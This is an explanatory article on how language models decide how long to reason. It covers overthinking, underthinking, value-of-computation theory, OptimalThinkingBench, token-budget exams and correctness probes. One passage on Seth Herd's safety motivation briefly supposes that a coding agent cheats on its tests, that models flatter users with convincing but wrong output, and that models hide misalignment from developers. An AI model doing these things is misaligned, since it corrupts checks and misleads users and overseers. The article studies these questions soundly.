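# Metacognition in language models: deciding when to think and when to stop

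## What it means for a language model to decide when to think

Metacognition means judging and directing one's own thinking. In language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it mostly means deciding how long to work on a question before answering, and stopping or giving up at a sensible moment. Researchers began studying this because models seemed to make these decisions badly even as they improved at almost everything else.

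The standard example is a simple sum. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024) reports how QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" The response was 901 tokens (word pieces) long and contained 13 solutions. The first took 39 tokens and was correct. Later ones counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and Roman numerals. The field started with the puzzle of why models that can solve hard problems spend so long on easy ones. Language models can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but those models are about two years newer than QwQ, so this contrast does not yet show that any one system does both.

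QwQ was an early reasoning model, a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it gives a final answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, and researchers measure its length in tokens. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) trace the usual training method to DeepSeek-R1. Developers first fine-tune a model on worked solutions. Then they have it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. Long traces and self-checking emerged under this training. Hu and colleagues also report that reasoning models make about as much use of their network's layers for each token as the models they were trained from, so the gains come from writing more text.

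The user, a router or the model itself can set the amount of thinking. The user can choose between a fast model and a reasoning model, or pick an effort setting such as low, medium or high. A router is a separate program that reads each question and sends it to a quicker or slower mode. The model can also decide, because its reasoning trace has no fixed length and ends when the model generates a closing marker. Commercial products have used all three arrangements. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic to expect users to choose well for every query. A router makes the choice for them but bases it on the question alone. Only the model has any access to its progress once it has started working.

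### Monitoring and control

The usual definition of metacognition comes from the study of human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into two levels. The object-level does the work, such as memorising a list of foreign words, and the meta-level holds a running model of that work. Monitoring carries information from the object-level up to the meta-level. Through control, the meta-level changes what the object-level does by starting, continuing or ending an action. Control brings back no information, so a system that manages its thinking also needs monitoring, and either can fail while the other works.

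Nelson and Narens also described a stopping rule. A learner sets a target level of mastery, judges the current level after each attempt, and moves on once the judgment reaches the target. Until then, the learner picks a strategy and spends more time. People follow this rule poorly. In 1988, Nelson and a colleague told college students to study each item until they were sure of getting it right on a test, and the students then recalled 49% of the items. They had a single turn at each item, so the figure may not describe study over several sessions. The students may have felt sure and been wrong, which is a monitoring failure, or felt unsure and stopped anyway, which is a control failure. The recall figure doesn't distinguish between the two, and experiments on when language models stop have the same ambiguity.

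In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), from Yale and the University of California, Irvine, apply the loop of monitoring and control to language models. Monitoring means judging uncertainty, performance or progress, and control means using those judgments to plan, choose a strategy or shift effort. Some researchers object that a next-word predictor has no real cognition to monitor and merely reproduces reflective-sounding text from its training data. Applying the loop doesn't require settling that dispute, because one can still test whether a model's decisions to stop or continue track how the work is going.

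Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the field uses "metacognition" loosely, often for any method that has a model review and revise its output, and their survey includes all such uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter test to each finding, based on what exactly the model monitors, how we know it does so, and whether the result affects what the model does next. For questions about stopping, the stricter test is the useful one, because a model can print "90% confident" and still reason for another thousand tokens.

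One measure of monitoring is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which questions need more work. For confidence to be useful there, it has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property that Liu and colleagues call metacognitive sensitivity. Psychologists divide this sensitivity by skill at the task itself to get the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answer, and a lower ratio means that it reflects only some of it. The survey gives ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 when researchers took confidence from the probabilities that small open models assign to their words, and about 0.62 to 0.92 when they had leading models state their confidence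 as a number. The two ranges come from different models and tasks, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

Liu and colleagues' survey has less evidence about control. They conclude that language models cannot reason well about how to divide limited effort among several problems, or about when to persist and when to move on. They cite only one study for this and note that little work exists.

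### The value of computation

Monitoring and control are the parts of a self-managing thinker, but they do not fix how much thought is right. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald supplied a standard for that in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated a step of thought as an action with a price. The value of computation is the expected gain from a further step, minus its cost. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as

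$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{P(b'\mid c)}\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here *b* is the thinker's current beliefs, *c* is a possible computation, and *b′* is the beliefs that might result from it. Each *a* is an available action, such as giving a particular answer, and *U* is how good that action turns out to be. The bracket compares the best choice after thinking with the best choice before. The thinker should perform the computation with the highest value, and act as soon as none has a value above zero.

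Suppose an answer is worth one dollar if right and nothing if wrong, and it currently has an 80% chance of being right. The next block of thought costs two cents and would raise that chance to 84%, adding four cents of expected value, so it is worth running. The block after it also costs two cents but would add only half a percentage point, worth half a cent, so the model should stop after the first block and answer. If the answer were worth ten dollars, the same half point would add five cents, and the second block would be worth running too. The right amount of thought therefore depends on what the answer is worth to somebody, which a model usually cannot tell from the question.

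A computation has value only if it might change the choice. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), written around 1990 and posted online much later, applied this idea to a program for the board game Othello. The program skipped any branch of the game tree if nothing it could find there would change which move looked best. In a small match of eight games, it beat a standard search six moves deep by six games to two while examining about a sixtieth as many positions. By the same standard, redoing 2 plus 3 in Roman numerals has negative value for a language model, because no plausible result would change the answer and the extra tokens use compute.

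Nobody can follow the rule exactly. Russell and Wefald themselves warned that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, as *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes. Practical systems often look only one step ahead, as the dollar example did, and this can make them stop too soon. Suppose the half-point block prepared for another block, and the two together raised the chance from 84% to 92%. The pair would cost four cents and bring in eight, but a system that considered only the next block would never start. Hard mathematics often requires long preparation that improves nothing until the last step.

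The formula also assumes that more thinking never makes answers worse on average. A thinker with coherent beliefs can always keep its present answer, so the expected gain from another step is never negative, and the step is only a mistake if it uses more resources than the gain is worth. This assumption fails for language models because more reasoning can introduce an error, which the model may then adopt.

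De Sabbata and colleagues turned the rule into a training signal. They scored each trace by how much it raised the model's probability of producing the correct answer, minus a penalty that grew with the logarithm of the trace's length. They then trained three small models, all now superseded, on the best-scoring traces. The models wrote 20–37% fewer tokens than under older methods, at about the same accuracy. The reductions were mostly on easy questions. Mistral-7B averaged 32 tokens on easy questions and 125 on hard ones, compared with 98 and 149 under a method without the penalty.

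*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) makes the same comparison of benefits and drawbacks for agents that operate software through its screen. Besides thinking or answering, these agents can call a tool or look at the screen again.

### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking is reasoning past the point where it helps. It is wasteful if it only uses more compute, and harmful if it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Underthinking is answering, or dropping a line of thought, before doing enough work. The studies that introduced these terms tested models that are now outdated.

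Chen and colleagues, who introduced the term overthinking, tested QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, from elementary-school exercises to high-school competitions. They used another model to split each response into separate solutions. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution had it more than 92% of the time and generally used less than 60% of the tokens. They also computed the share of tokens a model generates up to its first correct answer. For 2 plus 3, this was 39 out of 901, or 4.3%. The average over each test set, counting failures as zero, was between 42% and 52%.

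The two models also offered more solutions to easy problems than to hard ones. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the easiest competition problems and 3.9 on the hardest. Total tokens still rose with difficulty, as they should, even though the models rechecked their answers more on easier problems.

Some of this waste is visible only in hindsight. A model that has just produced its first solution has not yet confirmed that it is right, and a check that catches a few errors may be worth the extra tokens. On the competition problems, QwQ scored 93.0%, against 86.8% for the better of two conventional models, using about four times the tokens. On the elementary problems, it used three and a half times the tokens for a gain of 0.6 points. The models differ in more than thinking time, but the extra tokens look much less worthwhile on the elementary problems. Later work goes beyond mathematics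 and often measures overthinking by length. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), for example, counts tokens that bring little or no gain on simple queries as overthinking.

Wang and colleagues introduced the term "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (January 2025) to describe abandoning a promising line of reasoning too early. They ran QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three hard test sets in mathematics and science. Wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. So even a very long trace can show underthinking if the model starts many lines of reasoning and finishes none. It is less clear whether the switching caused the failures, because harder questions produce both more errors and longer searches, and a model without a workable idea will try several approaches.

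Harmful overthinking is harder to demonstrate than wasteful overthinking. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that errors accumulate with each step of written reasoning on tasks that require exact tracking, such as following a permutation through a series of moves. In their tests, accuracy without tools fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 moves. But because they measured depth by the smallest number of moves a puzzle requires, their result shows that written reasoning becomes unreliable on long problems, not that extra reasoning makes a model abandon a correct answer. To show that extra reasoning does harm, researchers need to follow a model on a single question past the point where it had the right answer.

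### OptimalThinkingBench

A model that never reasons cannot overthink, so it can pass a test that measures only overthinking, even if it fails problems that need reasoning. OptimalThinkingBench, which researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University published in 2025, scores overthinking and underthinking together.

The easy half has 1,327 general questions from 72 subject areas and 133 simple mathematics problems. One question is how many centimetres there are in a steel rod one metre long. A language model wrote the general questions, and Aggarwal and colleagues kept only those for which eight further sampled answers all matched the reference answer. The hard half has 550 puzzles of 11 kinds and 60 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. The researchers chose kinds of puzzle on which a very small model that reasons beat a model more than a hundred times its size that does not, by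 more than ten percentage points.

On the hard half the score is plain accuracy, and tokens are free. On the easy half, the researchers compute accuracy under every thinking budget from zero to 1,000 tokens, counting an answer as right only if the model stayed within the budget, and then average over the budgets. A correct answer that took *k* thinking tokens thus earns about 1 − *k*/1,000, and a correct answer that took more than 1,000 earns nothing. In Russell and Wefald's terms, each token costs a thousandth of a right answer. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two halves,

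$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot \mathrm{easy}\cdot \mathrm{hard}}{\mathrm{easy}+\mathrm{hard}}$$

which stays close to the lower of the two.

Aggarwal and colleagues evaluated 33 models, all since superseded, and none did well on both halves. OpenAI's o3 came first with 71.1%. A few of the results, including two models that can run with reasoning on or off:

| Model | Thinking tokens per easy question | Easy half | Hard half | Overall |
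|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, not reasoning | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, not reasoning | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

Qwen3-235B answered 98.3% of the easy questions correctly with reasoning on. It scored 14.6 on that half almost entirely because of a penalty for length, and a user who does not mind waiting would hardly notice the extra length.

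The overall score also mixes judgment with ability, so a model could decide perfectly when to think and still get a mediocre score. The researchers calculated that a perfect router for the Qwen3 family, using no reasoning on the easy half and full reasoning on the hard half, would score 61.2. That is well below o3, because the Qwen3 models still missed more than half of the hard problems. A real router scored 46.9, compared with 24.3 for reasoning on every problem.

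The factors that affected trace length are better evidence about the models' judgment. Models reasoned longer about engineering than about history, with no matching gain in accuracy. They also produced long traces for questions with numerical answers, even when those questions called for a simple fact. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to surface features of a question rather than to its difficulty.

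When the researchers simply added an instruction not to overthink, Qwen3 models used 23% fewer thinking tokens on the easy half of the questions and lost no accuracy there, though they still used more than 1,100 tokens per question. With heavier methods for shortening reasoning, accuracy on the hard half fell in five of six combinations of model and method, once by 13 points.

### Four views of the gap

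Researchers and commentators explain results like these in four ways. Seth Herd argues in *Human like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* that managing thought is a separate skill, which people have and language models largely lack. A second view is that models already have the relevant information, such as whether their current answer is likely to be right, but fail to act on it. A third is that training rewards correct answers but does little to encourage stopping at the right point. The fourth is that the problem is smaller than it looks, because much of the evidence comes from outdated models and from tests that penalize each token more heavily than most users would.

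## The view that managing thought is a separate skill which models lack

Seth Herd's view makes the strongest claim of the four about what models lack. Herd, who has published on the neuroscience of decision-making, distinguishes thinking from managing thought. Working out that three plus negative five is negative two is a cognitive skill, while the thought "better double-check that logic before answering" is metacognition. Herd defines a metacognitive skill as having such thoughts reliably and at the right moments, so someone could be excellent at arithmetic but poor at noticing when to check it. A shortage of these skills, Herd suspects, explains much of why language models seem so intelligent in some settings and so incompetent in others.

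### Herd's argument

People rarely notice their own metacognitive skills. A habit such as looking for another approach when the first one stalls may begin as a deliberate strategy, but repetition makes it fast, automatic and hard to describe. Herd compares this with expert skiers, who cannot identify most of the small skills that make up their expertise. Some brain circuits also help people manage their thinking. Regions such as the anterior cingulate cortex respond to conflict and error, and other circuits learn to stop actions that are likely to turn out badly.

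Language models learn mainly from writing, and people seldom write about these skills if they do not notice them. Grammar is visible in every sentence of a text, but reasoning is less directly visible, and the management of reasoning is the least visible. A published proof, for instance, usually leaves out the dead ends and the point where the author gave up on each.

Training on problems with checkable answers might help fill the gap, since a model that manages its thinking well should solve more of them, but Herd doubts it would fill all of it. Many researchers think this training mostly selects among behaviours a model has already learned from text, and does less to build new ones. If so, it would have little to select from where the text conveys a skill only faintly. Herd concedes that this inference is uncertain, because selection can also combine simple skills into complex ones. People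 can also guess at a better way of working, try it, and practise it until it becomes automatic, which gives them a further advantage.

All this is reason to expect a gap, but it doesn't show that one exists. Herd has the impression that models resemble people who don't check their logic unless told to, but calls this highly subjective and puts little weight on it. The essay also cites indirect evidence from probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) and from AbstentionBench, a test of whether models decline questions that have no answer.

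Herd is interested in metacognition because of AI safety. Developers plan to use AI systems for alignment research, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Herd fears that these systems will agree with users too readily and produce "slop", meaning convincing but wrong output, and that researchers will fail to catch it. A model that checked its own reasoning would produce less slop. Herd also expects better metacognition to make a model's behaviour more consistent. A coding agent about to cheat on its tests might notice that cheating went against most of its instructions and training. An agent with long-term memory might question a new goal before storing it as a priority.

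Herd cautions that metacognitive skill does not create good values, so it would make a badly aligned system more consistently misaligned. It could also hide misalignment from developers, and it would speed up AI progress in general. Herd explicitly does not advocate this work, and does not know whether the safety benefits would outpace the added capability. Herd also does not expect the gap to last, since developers have commercial reasons to close it and several simple methods look promising.

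### Human thinking aloud and model traces

Herd found only one study that directly compares the metacognition of people and reasoning models. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 elements of reasoning from the cognitive science literature. Five are metacognitive controls: self-awareness, awareness of context, strategy choice, goal management, and evaluation of whether the overall reasoning is on track. The researchers gathered about 192,000 traces from 18 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mark where each element appeared.

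For the comparison with people, participants recruited online thought aloud while solving problems, which produced 1,346 transcripts. The 30 problems required no expertise. Ten were well-structured story problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended cases. In one of these cases, a close friend takes a day or two to answer text messages, and the participant has to work out what is going on and what to do. Fifteen of the text models solved the same 30 problems.

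After adjusting for length, 25 of the 28 elements appeared more often in model traces than in human ones, including metacognitive elements such as choosing a strategy, managing goals and evaluating. People showed 7.5% more self-awareness and 21.6% more awareness of context. People leave out well-practised steps when they speak, so their transcripts may understate how often they used the other elements.

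People and models differed more clearly in when they showed the behaviour. People kept closer track of their goals and limits on open-ended problems than on well-structured ones, while models did so less. Models also checked their work much less on open-ended problems, while people checked about equally on both kinds. Li and colleagues suggest that models learned to check themselves during training on verifiable answers, and so check less when they have nothing to recompute. This fits Herd's account fairly well, because Herd thinks models lack the ability to know when to check.

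People and models also differed in their incorrect attempts. Metacognitive controls took up 25% of people's reasoning in incorrect attempts, compared with 17% in correct ones. Some of the increase came from remarks about not being good at this type of problem, so these participants were monitoring themselves. The models' share did not change significantly, and they checked individual steps 71% less in incorrect traces. People's reasoning was also much less coherent in incorrect attempts, whereas the models' incorrect reasoning read almost as coherently as their correct reasoning. That makes the models' errors harder for a reader to spot, which is Herd's worry about slop.

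Herd's essay relied on an earlier version of the study, and the revised results do not support all of its claims. Herd says that models narrow their range of strategies as problems become less structured, when they should widen it. In the revised version, both people and models used fewer elements on open-ended problems, and people cut back more, by 41% compared with 26% for models.

Li and colleagues then tried to supply the missing behaviour. For each type of problem, they identified the sequence of elements associated with success. On dilemmas, for example, successful traces isolated the competing positions, proposed resolutions, and then traced the consequences of each. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, turn each sequence into written instructions, which they placed before the problem. They tested the instructions on 15 open models, using 50 problems from each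 of 11 types. Each model had originally solved half of its problems and failed the other half, so the test could show whether the instructions made results worse as well as better.

The average score of the five strongest models rose from 59.0% to 64.3%. The middle five barely changed, and the weakest five lost 3.6 points. DeepScaleR-1.5B, a very small model, lost 13.1. The researchers attribute the losses to the difficulty of following a plan with several stages while solving a problem, which disrupts a weak model more than the plan helps it.

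Among the strongest models, the gains were largest on open-ended problems, at 9.7 points, and reached 18.8 on dilemmas. These figures are also the least certain. Dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 graded each response against a response by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. Some of the improvement may be a closer resemblance to Claude's way of answering. The 5.9-point gain on well-structured problems is smaller but easier to trust, because most of those problems have definite answers.

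If a page of instructions can bring out the behaviour, the model must already have had most of the skills it requires. Herd also reads the study as evidence that models are capable of metacognitive behaviours but don't use them unprompted. On this reading, they lack the separate skill of habitually using these behaviours at the right time.

### Adding a manager from outside

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meta-R1* that reasoning models have only the object-level of Nelson and Narens's scheme, and that generating text one token at a time interferes with self-monitoring. They therefore added a second language model to serve as the meta-level. Before the main model starts, the second model identifies the problem's given information, goal and constraints. It also rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, and this rating determines the main model's strategy and how many steps it may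 take.

While the main model works, the system counts certain words in each stretch of its trace. Frequent use of "wait" or "alternatively" suggests that the model is changing its approach, while "let" and "assume" mark a derivation that may contain an error. When either count passes a threshold, or too long has passed since the last check, the second model checks the latest stretch for errors. If it finds one, the system inserts the second model's advice into the main model's trace. Once the main model has used up its steps, the system inserts a line saying that the thinking is finished and makes it answer.

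Dong and colleagues tested this on three sets of mathematics problems, with two models that are long out of date. A model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) went from 84.0% to 85.7% average accuracy and used 33% fewer tokens. A model with 32 billion parameters went from 87.4% to 88.2% and used 28% fewer.

A manager can therefore save a good deal of work, but this is weak evidence that lacking one was the problem. With S-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the same 14-billion-parameter model reached 84.7% using 3,194 tokens per problem, fewer than the 3,831 that Dong and colleagues needed. The manager was itself a language model working from a few examples in its prompt. Language models can apparently do some of this supervision when it is their only task, which makes it harder to argue that next-word prediction prevents it.

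### An exam with one shared budget

An exam tests control more directly than a tally of behaviours in a transcript, because time spent on one question leaves less for the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model saw all the questions at once, with the points for each and a single token budget for the whole exam. It could work in any order, skip questions or come back to them. The researchers then asked for its final answers in a separate step that did not count towards the budget.

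The task is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. The budget is the capacity, the points are the values, and the tokens that each solution takes are the weights. Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for these four questions:

| Question | Points | Tokens to solve | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8,000 | 1.25 |
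| 2 | 6 | 3,000 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2,500 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4,000 | 1.5 |

A model that starts with question 1 uses 8,000 tokens on it, has too few left to solve any other question, and scores 10. If it skips question 1, it can solve the other three with 9,500 tokens and score 17. Calculating the value of computation on question 1 means subtracting the points that the same tokens would have earned on the other questions.

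Fan and colleagues call the ratio in the last column value density:

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases} v_i/w_i & \text{if the model can solve question } i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *v* is the number of points and *w* the number of tokens. Taking the questions with the most points per token first is a good rule but not always the best, because a question that needs many tokens may not fit in the remaining budget. A model sitting the exam isn't given *w*, so it has to estimate *w* from the question and revise the estimate as it works. The researchers measured *w* separately by giving each model each question on its own, with up to 40,960 tokens.

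To see where the effort went, they divided each trace at the labels Q1, Q2 and so on, and credited the text after a label to that question. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, with zero meaning no relation. The figures for position and difficulty each hold the other constant. These are the averages over all seven models:

| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
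|---|---|---|---|
| Effort with position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort with difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Effort with point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Solving order with position | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |
| Solving order with point value | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. As exams grew longer, they concentrated more of their effort on the early questions, and the points available made almost no difference. Harder questions got more tokens, but less consistently in longer exams. Fan and colleagues take this weakening as a sign that the models react to difficulty once they start a question and do not plan for it. The difficulty figures are the hardest to judge, though, because all questions carried equal points in this comparison. A good candidate short of time should then skip the questions that take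 longest, so a strong positive correlation between difficulty and tokens would not be a sign of skill either.

Coverage, the share of questions on which a model did substantial work, fell from 80% in the five-question exams to 40% in the twenty-question exams for the five older open models. For the two newer models, it fell from 64% to 23% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and 29% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro. Low coverage can be fine if a model picks the right questions, but in ten-question exams with random point values, the chosen questions overlapped with the densest ones by 59%, exactly the overlap expected by chance. They overlapped with the earliest ones by 76%. About a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model had failed when given each one alone, though it had only one attempt at each and might have succeeded on another.

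Prompts that called for planning helped only partly. One version told the models that questions differed in difficulty and cost, and that they should allocate their budget wisely. In the twenty-question exams, this raised the older models' coverage from 40% to 54%, but they followed the printed order about as closely as before, and the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. DeepSeek-V4 Pro followed the printed order more closely and covered slightly fewer questions. Telling the models they could skip questions raised coverage by less, and suggesting they recheck answers did not help.

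Fan and colleagues also gave the easiest questions the most points and then put the hardest questions first, so a good candidate would skip ahead. The two DeepSeek-V4 models mostly kept to the printed order and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy questions came first. The five older models' scores stayed roughly the same. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the order in which it worked on questions and their printed position fell from 0.73 to −0.25, meaning that it tended to work on later questions first. At least one small model from 2025 could therefore depart from the printed order when doing so earned more points, though not consistently.

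The researchers also divided the budget equally among the questions and had the models solve each one in a separate session, which gives some idea of how much poor rationing lowers scores. With five questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on the shared exam than with the equal split. With twenty, they scored 5.0 points lower, and all seven did worse on the shared exam. Separate sessions also remove the distraction of the other questions, so not all of that difference comes from rationing.

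Four of the models took a second set of exams on predicting the output of short computer programs. They again answered in the printed order almost perfectly (correlation 0.99), regardless of points. Coverage in the twenty-question exams was only 21% to 23%, but the budget was enough for only about three typical questions, so no strategy could have covered much more.

### Making the plan before solving

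A model in the exam has to solve problems and ration its thinking at the same time. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026) separated the two tasks in *TRIAGE*. They gave a model a pool of about 30 problems and required it to commit to a plan before solving any of them. The plan listed the problems it would attempt, in order, with a number of tokens for each. They had already run the same model on every problem, so they knew which ones it solved and how many tokens each took. In the main comparison, they set the budget at half the total tokens the pool had taken.

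Every problem was worth one point, so this tests judgments of difficulty and cost but not attention to value. The score places a plan between a random order and the best plan available to someone who knew all the outcomes in advance:

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\text{plan}}-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{random}}}$$

*V* is the number of points earned. A plan no better than a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

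Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored each plan twice, once treating its token allocations as advisory and once as binding. Suppose a model allocates 1,000 tokens to a problem that took it 4,000. If the allocation is advisory, the model uses 4,000 tokens and gets the point. If it is binding, the model uses up the 1,000 tokens and gets no point. Across 20 models, some of which ran both with and without extended reasoning, plans averaged 0.10 when allocations were advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. The negative figure somewhat overstates the failure, because the random order in the formula uses the true token count for each problem rather than an estimate.

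Most of the drop came from underestimating how many tokens the problems needed. The plans gave 80% of the chosen problems too few tokens, typically by a factor of four. When the researchers kept the chosen problems and their order but gave each problem the tokens it actually needed plus 20%, 89% of the difference between the two scores disappeared. Splitting the budget equally removed 57% of the difference. The same weakness appeared when the model had already solved every problem in the pool, so it was not just a failure to recognise impossible problems.

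The models also didn't stick to their own estimates. The researchers told three of them how many tokens they had allocated and had them solve problems again. The models stayed within that number on between 6% and 37% of problems. In another small trial, the same three models could revise their plans after each problem. The revising took about three times as many tokens as the solving, which would fail the value-of-computation test.

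Some models still chose problems very well. GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, scored 0.93 on programming problems with half the full budget and 1.00 with three-quarters of it when the token allocations were advisory. It had put the problems it could solve with few tokens near the front of its plan. When the same half-budget plan was binding, it scored −0.29 because its token allocations were wrong. It did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, where its advisory score was 0.32 with reasoning on. These results suggest that ranking problems by how many tokens they need is a different ability from predicting the number of tokens, and that a model can be good at ranking in one subject but not in another.

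### A missing skill or an unfamiliar task?

The tasks in both experiments are unusual for a language model. Reasoning models typically train on one problem at a time, so spending more on one problem takes nothing away from another. The models in the exam experiment received their budget once, in the prompt, and had no running count as they wrote, whereas a student in an exam can look at a clock. The standard prompt also ended with the instruction "Think through each question carefully to maximize your total score", which could easily encourage a model to take every question in turn.

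Part of the failure in the planning results looks more like unfamiliarity with measuring work in tokens than the absence of a general skill. Predicting how many tokens a solution will take is a strange kind of self-knowledge, like predicting how many words you will say to yourself while doing a crossword. A model can fail at that and still have a good sense of which problems are worth attempting, as GLM 5.1 did on programming.

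The task's format is a weaker explanation for why the models did not favor questions worth more points. The point values were printed beside the questions, and a model does not need to know how many tokens an answer will take to prefer a fifteen-point question to a one-point question. Advising the models to plan did not produce this preference, and it was missing in both mathematics and code. Wording alone also seems to matter little. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta presented their planning task to two models in neutral terms, as a job for an autonomous agent, and as a timed exam. The half-budget scores moved by no more than 0.13, although all three versions had the same unusual structure.

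Herd could reply that an unfamiliar format is exactly where a metacognitive skill should be evident. On Herd's account, much of the skill is remembering to apply a strategy when the situation calls for it, and a model that rations its effort only in tasks it has practised would lack that part. This defence is reasonable, but people may not meet its standard either, since Herd also notes that human metacognition seems to vary with expertise in the subject.

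Further experiments would help separate the explanations. If a short period of practice on exams, or a visible count of the remaining tokens, led models to consider how many points each question is worth, the format would be the main problem. If models learned to ration their thinking on mathematics exams but went back to answering in the printed order on another kind of task, Herd's view would look stronger. Fan and colleagues mention ROI-Reasoning, a method that trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared budget, but with the questions in a fixed order.

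The choice of models limits both conclusions. Five of the seven models in the exam experiment were open models from 2025 with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4. The planning study included smaller products from the leading American companies, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Chinese models such as Kimi K2.5. Neither study tested a flagship model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Neither gave its task to people, so the results don't show whether models ration their effort worse than humans do. People have a poor record of deciding when to stop studying, so we shouldn't assume they would do better.

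## The view that models have the information but do not act on it

A model that answers exam questions in printed order may have no information about which ones deserve its effort, or it may have the information and not act on it. Its behaviour looks the same either way. On the second view, monitoring mostly works but control fails. A reasoning model's activations contain a fair estimate of whether its current answer is right, but this estimate has too little influence on when the model stops.

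If this view is correct, the problem should be fairly easy to fix, because the model doesn't need to learn a new skill. A small program that read the model's estimate and ended the reasoning at the right moment would save many tokens with little loss of accuracy. Researchers have built such programs, and they work to some extent.

### What a probe can show

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, its activations. To build a probe for correctness, researchers run the model on problems with known answers and save the activations at each point where the reasoning trace reaches an answer. They label each saved list "right" or "wrong". Then they fit a weight for every number in the list so that the weighted sum comes out high for right answers and low for wrong ones:

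$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}+b)$$

Here **e** is the list of activations, **w** the weights and *b* a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. The researchers then test the probe on problems that were not in its training data.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. A mechanic can learn to tell from an engine's sound that a bearing is wearing out, but the sound plays no part in how the engine runs. The probe was also trained on answers labelled right or wrong, and the model has no such labels while it works. And the probe may have detected something other than correctness. If the activations merely reflect that a question is easy, a probe can score well by predicting "right" on easy questions, yet be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one on the same question. To find out whether a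 model uses the information, researchers have to change that information in the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Probes for intermediate answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models, all now outdated. They split each reasoning trace into stretches at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer each stretch reached and checked whether it was correct. The probe received only the activations at the last token of the stretch. In many cases, a weighted sum of these activations worked as well as a small neural network.

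The AUC of such a probe is the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The probe's probabilities were well calibrated on MATH, with an average error of about 3 percentage points. Its accuracy of 80% is less informative, because roughly three quarters of the model's intermediate answers were right. For a larger model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the AUC exceeded 0.9 on the harder AIME competition, but that test had only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems.

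A tenth of the way through a stretch of reasoning, before the model had written its answer, a probe could predict whether the answer would be right with about 65% accuracy, compared with 79% at the end. The early figure is weak evidence of monitoring, because most answers were right and the probe may have been detecting the question's difficulty. A probe on a similar model without reasoning training did much worse, which suggests that training on long reasoning traces strengthens the signal.

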